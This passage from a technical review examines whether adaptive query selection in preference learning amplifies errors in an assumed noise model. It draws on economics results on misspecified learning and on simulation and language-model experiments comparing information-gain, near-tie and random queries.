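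In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, but the seller considers only straight-line demand curves that are too flat to pass through both points. If the seller always charged one price, the fitted line would make the other look more profitable. The only fixed point is a mixture in which the seller charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other. The seller then expects revenue of about 67 at either price, although the true averages are 68 and 20.

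The exchange-rate learner from the earlier example behaves similarly when the person habitually picks good A in close decisions. Its estimate settles at 2.5, where it predicts an even split between the two goods. The answers on neither side match that prediction, since the person picks A 27% of the time just below 2.5 and 70% of the time just above it. But about 54% of the questions lie just above 2.5 and 46% just below, so the answers combined are split evenly.

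Every estimate between 2.5 and 3.5 is a fixed point for the learner that faces the person who flips a coin in close decisions. Economists call such a belief self-confirming because it is right about everything the learner observes and wrong only about questions the learner never asks. The learner that faces the habitual chooser, however, could detect its error by sorting the answers it has received by the size of the offer.

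### Beliefs that never settle

The loop may not converge. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) analyses a seller who considers two possible demand curves, both wrong. When the seller is nearly sure of the first curve, the best price under it produces sales that fit the second curve better. The reverse happens when the seller is nearly sure of the second, so a patient seller switches back and forth forever.

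A preference learner can fall into the same cycle. Suppose the car considers only the hurried and cautious rewards and assumes β = 2, while the passenger is hurried and has a β of 0.5. It can ask two questions:

- Trip G is 20 mph faster than trip H but leaves 10 metres less room. The reward difference, G minus H, is 2 for a hurried passenger and 0 for a cautious one.
- Trip F is 10 mph slower than trip E but leaves 20 metres more room. The reward difference, F minus E, is 0 for a hurried passenger and 2 for a cautious one.

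When the car favours "hurried", the question about G and H has the higher information gain. The hurried reward predicts that the passenger will pick G 98% of the time, but this noisy passenger picks it only 73% of the time. The 73% rate is closer to the even split predicted by the cautious reward, so the natural log of the odds in favour of "hurried" falls by an average of 0.40 per answer.

When the car considers "cautious" more probable, it asks the passenger to choose between F and E. The cautious reward predicts that the passenger will choose F 98% of the time, but the passenger chooses each equally often, so each answer raises the log-odds of "hurried" by 1.33 on average. The car therefore keeps switching between the two rewards. In the long run, it considers the correct reward more probable 77% of the time but never settles on it permanently.

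If the car instead picked one of the two questions at random each time, the log-odds of "hurried" would rise by an average of 0.46 per answer, and the car would settle on the correct reward. Only the adaptive version fails, although both assume the same wrong β. The cycle appears whenever the passenger's β is below about 0.8.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that beliefs converge if one candidate fits at least as well as the other for every action. This condition fails in the car example, where the cautious reward better fits the answers about G and H, while the hurried reward better fits those about F and E.

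### When feedback enlarges or shrinks a mistake

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who is certain of a false belief while learning about something else. An employee who overrates their own ability blames a team's disappointing results on colleagues and takes over more of the work. The results get worse, and the employee's opinion of the colleagues falls further. Similarly, a learner with a fixed wrong β can explain surprising answers only by changing its estimate of the reward.

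One of their models makes the effect easy to calculate. Output is the person's ability plus an unknown outside factor, minus a loss that grows with the gap between the person's action and that factor. Suppose the loss is 0.5 per unit of gap. The table shows how far the person's belief about the factor ends up from the truth.

| Mistake about ability | Action fixed at the correct value | Action follows the person's beliefs |
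|---|---|---|
| Overrates it by 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Underrates it by 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

Letting a person's actions respond to their beliefs triples their error if they are overconfident and cuts it by two-thirds if they are underconfident. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a similar pattern in the laboratory, where letting overconfident people gather their own information sometimes made their beliefs worse.

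Heidhues and colleagues also identify an exception. If ability and the outside factor affect output only through one combined quantity, the person's two errors cancel and cause no lasting harm. The same is true of a preference learner with unrestricted weights, because the size of its reward can compensate for a wrong β, but it is not true of the car.

### Which conditions carry over

Esponda and Pouzo's result about beliefs applies to preference learning with little change. If the query distribution stabilizes, beliefs concentrate on the rewards that fit best under that distribution. Their proof assumes a finite set of actions, a bounded set of parameters and a model whose predictions vary smoothly with those parameters. The model must also be able to assign positive probability to every answer that might occur. A logistic learner with a fixed pool of pairs and bounded weights meets these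 conditions, but a learner that assumes a perfectly consistent person may not, because one mistake would rule out the true reward.

The condition on actions needs more adjustment because information gain depends on the learner's uncertainty, whereas the seller's revenue depends only on the price and the sales. Once the learner is certain, every question has zero gain, so the condition excludes none of them. A useful definition has to rank the questions while the learner is still uncertain.

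After n answers, the covariance matrix Σ is approximately M⁻¹/n, where M is the average of β²p(1 − p)·xxᵀ over the questions asked so far. The number of answers affects all scores equally, so at a fixed point the learner asks only about pairs with the highest value of

p(1 − p)·xᵀM⁻¹x

The learner computes p from its estimated reward and assumed β. The fixed point is therefore the set of questions that would be most informative if the person matched the learner's model, which the real person may not.

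Most preference learners look only one question ahead, like the short-sighted agents in Esponda and Pouzo's main result. Those agents also receive small random shocks to their payoffs, which keep a tiny change in belief from causing an abrupt change in behaviour. A learner that turns its scores into selection probabilities also changes its choices gradually, but one that always takes the top-scoring pair can switch abruptly.

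Fudenberg and colleagues also describe how an impatient seller who is unsure about demand can settle on a price that reveals nothing about it, because that price is the most profitable choice under uncertainty. A learner that uses information gain avoids this problem because an uninformative question scores zero and is never preferred while a better one is available. Volume removal gives its highest score to a comparison of two identical trips, so a learner that uses it could keep asking uninformative questions indefinitely.

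Even when a fixed point exists, the learner may not reach it. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that an action can be a long-run outcome only if it is optimal under every belief that fits its results equally well. A learner with several unknown weights is therefore unlikely to settle on a single pair, because many rewards fit the answers to one comparison and the learner can still gain information by asking a question that separates them.

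### Scores designed for a wrong model

Recent proposals change the acquisition score. Abdulsamad and colleagues pair their worst-case version of information gain with the update that raises each likelihood to a power α. In the ±2 example, α = 0.5 gives a car with β = 1 exactly the beliefs it would have had with the correct β of 0.5. But the worst-case score still ranks symmetric questions by the size of the difference, so it would not account for the ±1.5 question being easier to answer. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* uses a loss function both to update beliefs and to weight each possible answer in the score, so data that look contaminated have less influence on both. In a simulated search for two signal sources with some corrupted readings, ordinary information gain wasted measurements and failed to locate the sources, while the new score located both. The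 method's main loss function requires measurements on a continuous scale, so a system that only records which of two options a person picked would need a different one.

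## Experiments comparing adaptive and random queries

To test whether adaptive querying amplifies errors in the noise model, an experiment needs a control in which the model is correct and a record of whether the selected questions were near ties. Few published experiments have both, and most change what the simulated person values instead of how noisily the person chooses.

### A wrong model of value

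Sloman and colleagues compared adaptive and random questions under correct and incorrect models. They first simulated ordinary regressions in which the true relationship was a parabola. A learner took 100 measurements between x = 0 and x = 100, choosing the points either by information gain or at random. The researchers repeated this for 1,000 parabolas and scored each learner by its negative log-likelihood on new observations from the whole range. This penalty is large when the learner gave those observations a low probability.

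Learners that fitted a parabola or a cubic curve improved faster with adaptive measurements, though adaptive and random measurements led to the same final penalty. Adaptive measurements led to a higher final penalty for a learner that fitted a straight line and for one that fitted a parabola when the truth was a cubic. The harm grew with the distance between the truth and the best available fit. Tang and colleagues later found a similar disadvantage for information gain in their curve-fitting task.

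The harm in these results came from an unrepresentative set of measurements, not from earlier answers influencing later questions. In a linear regression with a fixed noise level, the learner's uncertainty depends on where it has measured, not on the values it observed. It could therefore choose all 100 measurements in advance, and they would be the same for every parabola. Sloman and colleagues had expected a worse model to do more harm by misdirecting the measurements, but that can't have happened here.

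Their second experiment used choices. The simulated person saw one of 200 randomly generated gambles, each with a chance p of winning G dollars and otherwise a loss of L dollars, and could accept it or decline it for no change. The learner assumed a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

V = p·G^α − (1 − p)·L^α

and the person accepts with probability σ(εV). The learner had to find α, and ε is the steepness of the choice rule, the counterpart of β. After each of 100 questions, the researchers scored the learner's predictions for all 200 gambles, and they ran 1,000 simulations.

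When the person followed the learner's formula, adaptive and random questions led to almost the same final penalty, and adaptive questions got there faster. The researchers then simulated people who followed prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better. Such a person distorts the probabilities and gives losses extra weight:

V = w(p)·G^α − λ·w(1 − p)·L^α, with w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ)

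With these people, the adaptive learner had a systematically higher penalty than the random one.

For a gamble with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $8, the learner with α = 0.8 predicts that the person accepts 63% of the time. A person with the same α, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 accepts only 33% of the time. The learner cannot represent this behavior with any positive α, because at even odds its formula gives a positive value to every gamble with a larger gain than loss.

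The learner's assumed noise was correct in this comparison, since ε was 1 for both the person and the learner. The result is therefore evidence that adaptive questions can amplify an error in the utility function. It is weaker evidence about near ties, because Sloman and colleagues do not report how close the selected gambles were to an even split. They may not have been very close, because the single unknown α sets the size of the values as well as their curvature. For a 60% chance of winning $50 against a 40% chance of losing $50, the predicted acceptance rate rises from 55% at α = 0 to over 99.9% at α = 1. An even chance of winning or losing $50 is an exact tie at every α, so it would have no information gain.

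### Why assuming more noise reduced the harm

Sloman and colleagues next made the learner assume more noise than there was. When they raised the assumed standard deviation in the regressions from the correct value of 100 to 1,000, the disadvantage of adaptive measurements nearly vanished.

Assuming more noise could have reduced the harm in two ways. A learner that assumes more noise selects slightly different measurements, which might be safer, and it also makes less confident predictions. To separate these effects, the researchers gave this learner the measurements that the original learner would have chosen. The harm fell by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the benefit came from the less confident predictions.

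Making forecasts more cautious by widening them doesn't change the best-fitting line if the measurement points stay the same, and neither does giving every answer less weight. Wider forecasts do reduce the penalty for a bad line, because they still give some probability to observations far from their centre. Sloman and colleagues measured misspecification in these regressions as the average divergence between the truth and the best line, and the largest value was 4.44 nats. As in the earlier parabola example, a line through the two ends of the range has six times the mean squared error of the best line. The table uses these figures to calculate the divergence for three fits.

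| Assumed standard deviation | Perfect curve | Best line | Line through the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 0 | 4.44 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 1.85 | 2.07 |

The line through the ends is equally wrong in both rows. Assuming ten times too much noise cuts its penalty from 26.6 to 2.07 nats, but also gives a perfect curve a penalty of 1.81 nats. This assumption might greatly help someone who acts on the forecast's stated confidence, but it would not help someone who only wanted the line.

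In the gamble experiment, lowering the learner's assumed ε to 0.1 while keeping the person's at 1 also removed the harm from adaptive questions. The same mechanism, a smaller penalty for unexpected answers, probably contributed. If a learner predicts acceptance with 99% probability and the person declines, the penalty is 4.6 nats. Reducing ε to a tenth lowers the prediction to 61% and the penalty to 0.95 nats. But the researchers didn't repeat this test with fixed questions, as they did for the regressions, so a change in the selected gambles may also have helped.

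In a third experiment with yes-or-no outcomes, the true log-odds followed a parabola, but the learner modeled them as a straight line multiplied by a fixed steepness. Adaptive selection did worse than random selection at all three steepness settings, but the gap was smaller at the lower settings. The line's coefficients could cancel any steepness, just as unrestricted weights can cancel a wrong β, so the steepness could affect the results only through the learner's prior.

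The researchers recommend assuming more noise when a model is in doubt, though they acknowledge that this weakens the conclusions a learner can draw from limited data. They also suggest adding some exploratory questions. Ghosal and colleagues also advise assuming more noise, by erring on the low side with β.

### Noisy answers and unstable preferences

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues varied the simulated person in more ways in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). Their motivating case is a survey that asks which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each simulated person weighed 3 to 15 features, and the learner asked 5 to 50 questions, then fitted a linear classifier to the answers. The researchers measured how often the classifier predicted the person's choice in 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

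The experiments compared random questions with two adaptive rules. One rule picked the pair closest to an even split under the current estimate, and the other used the information-gain score of Houlsby and colleagues. Each rule searched 1,000 new candidate pairs at every step. Both beat random questions when the person was consistent and the linear model was correct.

The first kind of inconsistency was response noise. The person computed the reward difference correctly, then added a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ before choosing, so errors were most common near ties, as in the logistic rule. Choosing questions by information gain beat random questions even at high σ, and at σ = 2 its lead appeared after as few as 20 comparisons. Choosing the closest pair beat random questions only when σ was small, and did about as well as them at larger σ. Du and colleagues found the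 same division in the Chatbot Arena data, where choosing the least certain prediction did much worse than choosing for information.

The noise at σ = 2 was moderate. If the features are independent and spread evenly from 1 to 10, a person whose reward depends on five features would choose the lower-reward option in about 12% of random comparisons. In a real kidney-allocation survey cited by Keswani and colleagues, participants departed from their usual answer to certain repeated questions 10% to 18% of the time.

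Response noise is the closest published counterpart to a test of a wrong β, but the classifier that processed the answers in the final step had no β. Its accuracy depended only on the direction of the weights. The experiment therefore shows that adaptive selection can work even when answers near ties are noisy. It does not test what happens when a learner with a fixed scale assumes the wrong amount of noise.

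The second kind was preference noise, in which the person drew new weights around a fixed average before each comparison. Both adaptive rules performed about as well as random questions at almost every noise level above zero, and above σ = 1 no method learned the preferences well.

A likely explanation is that when the weights vary, the error in the reward difference grows in proportion to the feature differences. Doubling the feature differences then doubles both the reward difference and the noise, so the answer becomes no more reliable. This would explain why the large trade-offs that information gain favours lost their advantage. With the wrong kind of noise model, the learner lost the benefit of choosing its questions, but it did not do clearly worse than with random ones.

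The two experiments also differ in the amount of noise. With features spread evenly from 1 to 10, preference noise with σ = 1 disturbs a random comparison about as much as response noise with σ = 4. Some of the contrast between the experiments' results may come from that difference alone.

Adaptive selection did worst when the simulated person switched to new weights after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons, for example by starting to judge on a single feature. With five features and an early switch, information gain overtook random questions again within about 10 to 20 comparisons. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30, both adaptive rules often did no better than random questions for the rest of the questionnaire. Both the adaptive and the random learners fitted some outdated answers, but only the adaptive ones had used those answers to pick their questions. Smaller changes, such as dropping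 all but the four most important features, harmed adaptive selection much less.

Keswani and colleagues also tested cases where the learner assumed the wrong form of utility. Some simulated people followed a short decision tree, some let the weight of one feature depend on another, and some used features the learner could not see. After 30 comparisons, adaptive selection still did better than random selection when the mismatch was small, but not when it was large. With decision trees and few features, it did about as well as random selection or slightly worse.

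That is milder than the harm in the gamble experiment, perhaps partly because of the measure. Accuracy counts all wrong predictions equally, while negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A learner that correctly predicts which option a person prefers but misestimates how strongly would score well on accuracy and poorly on negative log-likelihood.

### Errors concentrated near an even split

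Two experiments outside preference learning test more directly whether wrong answers to near-tie questions cancel the benefit of asking them. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, used three public data sets: tumour measurements, images of banknotes and telescope signals. A logistic regression started with 20 correct labels and then received 100 more labels, five at a time. One version always selected the examples whose predictions were closest to even, which were near ties under the learned model. The other selected examples at random.

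Up to 30% of the new labels were wrong, and the learner's model did not account for these errors. In one condition, every label was equally likely to be wrong, while in another, errors were more likely on difficult examples, meaning those for which a separate model gave nearly even predictions. Uy repeated each condition 100 times and averaged accuracy over the whole learning process, giving the two classes equal weight.

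With correct labels, uncertainty sampling led random querying by 1.45 percentage points on the banknote data, 1.77 on the tumour data and 1.09 on the telescope signal data. On average, it stayed ahead in every condition, with up to 30% of labels wrong. At six of the eight noise levels on the tumour data, errors concentrated on difficult examples cut the lead by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than evenly spread errors did. Uy found no such difference on the other two data sets.

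Asking about hard examples could do harm because the learner collects more wrong labels, or because wrong labels near the boundary do more damage than those elsewhere. Uy separated these explanations with a control in which errors fell at random but made up the same share of the learner's labels on average. Errors near the boundary were not reliably more harmful in any condition, and on the telescope data they were significantly less harmful at two noise levels, by 1.38 and 1.89 points.

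The telescope data also show how much the comparison between uncertainty sampling and random sampling depends on the measure. The table gives the difference between the two methods after 120 correct labels.

| Measure on the telescope data | Uncertainty sampling minus random (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, classes weighted equally | +1.12 |
| Average precision | −2.21 |
| Signals found at a 1% false-alarm rate | −3.20 |
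| Signals found at a 10% false-alarm rate | −9.23 |

Average precision measures how well the model ranks signals above background. Questions near the boundary made the learner better at classifying examples but worse at ranking them, even though every label in this comparison was correct. A preference learner that asks mainly about near ties could likewise get better at identifying the preferred option but worse at judging how strongly it is preferred.

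In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable result with harsher errors. Their simulated labelers had accuracies between 50% and 95% and were more likely to make mistakes when the classifier was less certain. The table compares random sampling with entropy sampling, which picks the least certain predictions, when examples are assigned to labelers at random. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

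| Data set | Random, milder errors | Entropy, milder errors | Random, severe errors | Entropy, severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.230 | 0.205 |
| Radar signals | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
| Sonar | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Spam | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.230 | 0.143 |
| Forest types | 0.396 | 0.388 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Random sampling won on four data sets under the milder errors and on three under the severe ones. Much of the difference from Uy's results comes from the rule for generating errors. Ahadi and colleagues computed a noise level for each label and made the label wrong whenever that level reached 0.2. In the milder version with two classes, a labeler with an accuracy below 71% is always wrong at an even split between the classes, and a more accurate one is always right. On average, about 47% of labels at an even split are wrong in the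 milder version and about 83% in the severe version.

Uy kept every chance of error below 45%, so the more common label was correct everywhere and enough answers would still locate the boundary. When 47% of labels near the boundary are wrong, an answer there tells the learner almost nothing. When 83% are wrong, most answers mislead the learner, as they did when a learner kept asking a person who habitually picked good A in close decisions. Whether the majority answer near a tie is still correct matters more than the size of the error rate.

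Ahadi and colleagues' simulation probably overstates the danger for preference learning, because it makes the labelers' mistakes depend on the learner's uncertainty. A real passenger's mistakes depend on the passenger's own preferences. Early in learning, a car may be quite unsure about a trade-off that the passenger finds easy.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

For language models, the 2026 results point in different directions, partly because the selection rules do. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue in favour of near ties. A reward model that must predict which of two replies people prefer has to settle the sign of each reward difference, and small differences take the most answers to settle. Their rule scores each pair by

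margin of error of the estimated difference − size of the estimated difference

A pair with an estimated difference of 2 and a margin of 1 scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the learner does not query it. A pair with a difference of 0.2 and a margin of 0.3 scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so it remains a candidate for querying.

They prove that this can save many questions. Suppose there are 15 unrelated comparisons, and 14 have a reward difference of 1 while the last has a difference of 0.1. A learner that reduces its uncertainty about all of them equally needs a number of answers proportional to 15/0.1², or 1,500. The new rule needs a number proportional to 15 + 1/0.1², or 115, because it stops asking about the clear pairs. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

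The proof assumes that the choice model is correct and that no pair is an exact tie. A person who chooses at random when the difference between two options falls below an indifference threshold would violate both assumptions. The estimated difference for such a pair would stay near zero, and the learner could spend most of its remaining questions on a pair whose answers contain no information.

Zhao and Jun then tested the rule on the Anthropic HH data, a collection of human choices between two chatbot replies. They kept the language model fixed, trained only a linear reward on top of it and selected 50 comparisons at a time. They averaged the results over 50 runs. With their rule, the reward predicted held-out human choices better than with random selection or four other methods. Pure uncertainty sampling did worse at first but eventually about as well as the new rule. A D-optimal design,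 which ignores how close a pair is to a tie, did well at first but then stopped improving.

The researchers also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two separate reward models evaluated the selected replies. The new rule beat all five alternatives on average at three budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero.

This is the best evidence that near-tie queries can work on real human choices, which are unlikely to follow the logistic rule exactly. It is a limited test of amplification, because the noise model was not varied and the main measure was the share of choices predicted correctly. Near-tie learners tend to do well on that measure whatever the shape of the noise curve.

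In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, uncertainty sampling, which queries near ties, performed worst of six methods even though the simulated answers followed the logistic model the methods assumed. The pool held 60 pairs with large reward differences and 40 with small ones, and the 40 all varied along a single direction in feature space. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40 and learned little about the other directions, so its estimates for many of the other 60 pairs stayed uncertain. Without a control in which the noise model is correct, researchers could easily mistake this effect for amplification of errors in the model.

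Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of replies without first fitting a separate reward model. The model kept generating new replies, and an AI judge picked the better one in each selected pair. The active method took the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of replies with the largest estimated reward difference, so its queries were as far from ties as the pool allowed.

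Random selection still did at least as well in most settings. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the trained model's replies better than the starting model's.

| Task | Trained model | Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
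| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. The active method also took about 20 times as long per round. Oh and colleagues suggest that pairs drawn from the model's own current replies are already informative, so selecting them carefully adds little.

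The active method's clearest advantage was stability. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from a weaker judge, random selection cut its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Each average covers only three runs, which varied enormously because some collapsed and others did not. A collapsed model can also have a high win rate. In one run, the model ended up returning empty replies to all 16 test prompts while its win rate rose above 70%.

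These results weaken the case for active selection in general. They provide no evidence about querying near ties, which the method avoided. The researchers also did not compare correct and incorrect noise models, and they tested only one active rule and models with up to seven billion parameters.

### The missing experiment on β and the indifference threshold

A literature search found no experiment that makes only β or only the indifference threshold wrong and then compares information-gain queries with random ones.

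Several studies come close to testing whether adaptive querying amplifies errors in the assumed noise model. Sloman and colleagues set the assumed steepness too low, but only for people whose utility was also modeled wrongly, and they never set it too high. They leave a learner that estimates its noise parameter to later work. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two uses of β, but their robot chose between kinds of feedback.

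Bıyık and colleagues tested how knowing the indifference threshold affects learning, using 100 simulated users who could answer "About Equal". The learner chose its questions by information gain and was either given the threshold or not. It learned better with the threshold, but the "About Equal" option helped even when the threshold was unknown. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with random questions, so we can't tell from this result whether adaptive selection makes an unknown threshold more harmful.

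The usual tests of new methods leave open whether adaptive querying amplifies errors in the noise model. Ellis and colleagues simulated people who answered by the standard logistic rule, with β set so that about 95% of their answers agreed with the true reward. If that rate held for the questions the learners asked, few of those questions can have been near ties. In the user studies with robots, real people answered adaptive questions, but nobody knows their true rewards or noise, so these studies can't show how much of the remaining error a wrong β caused.

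The missing simulation would take little compute. It would need weights on a fixed scale and enough questions for the posterior to narrow. Researchers could then record the true reward difference for every question and score the learned reward on both the choices it predicts and the confidence of those predictions.
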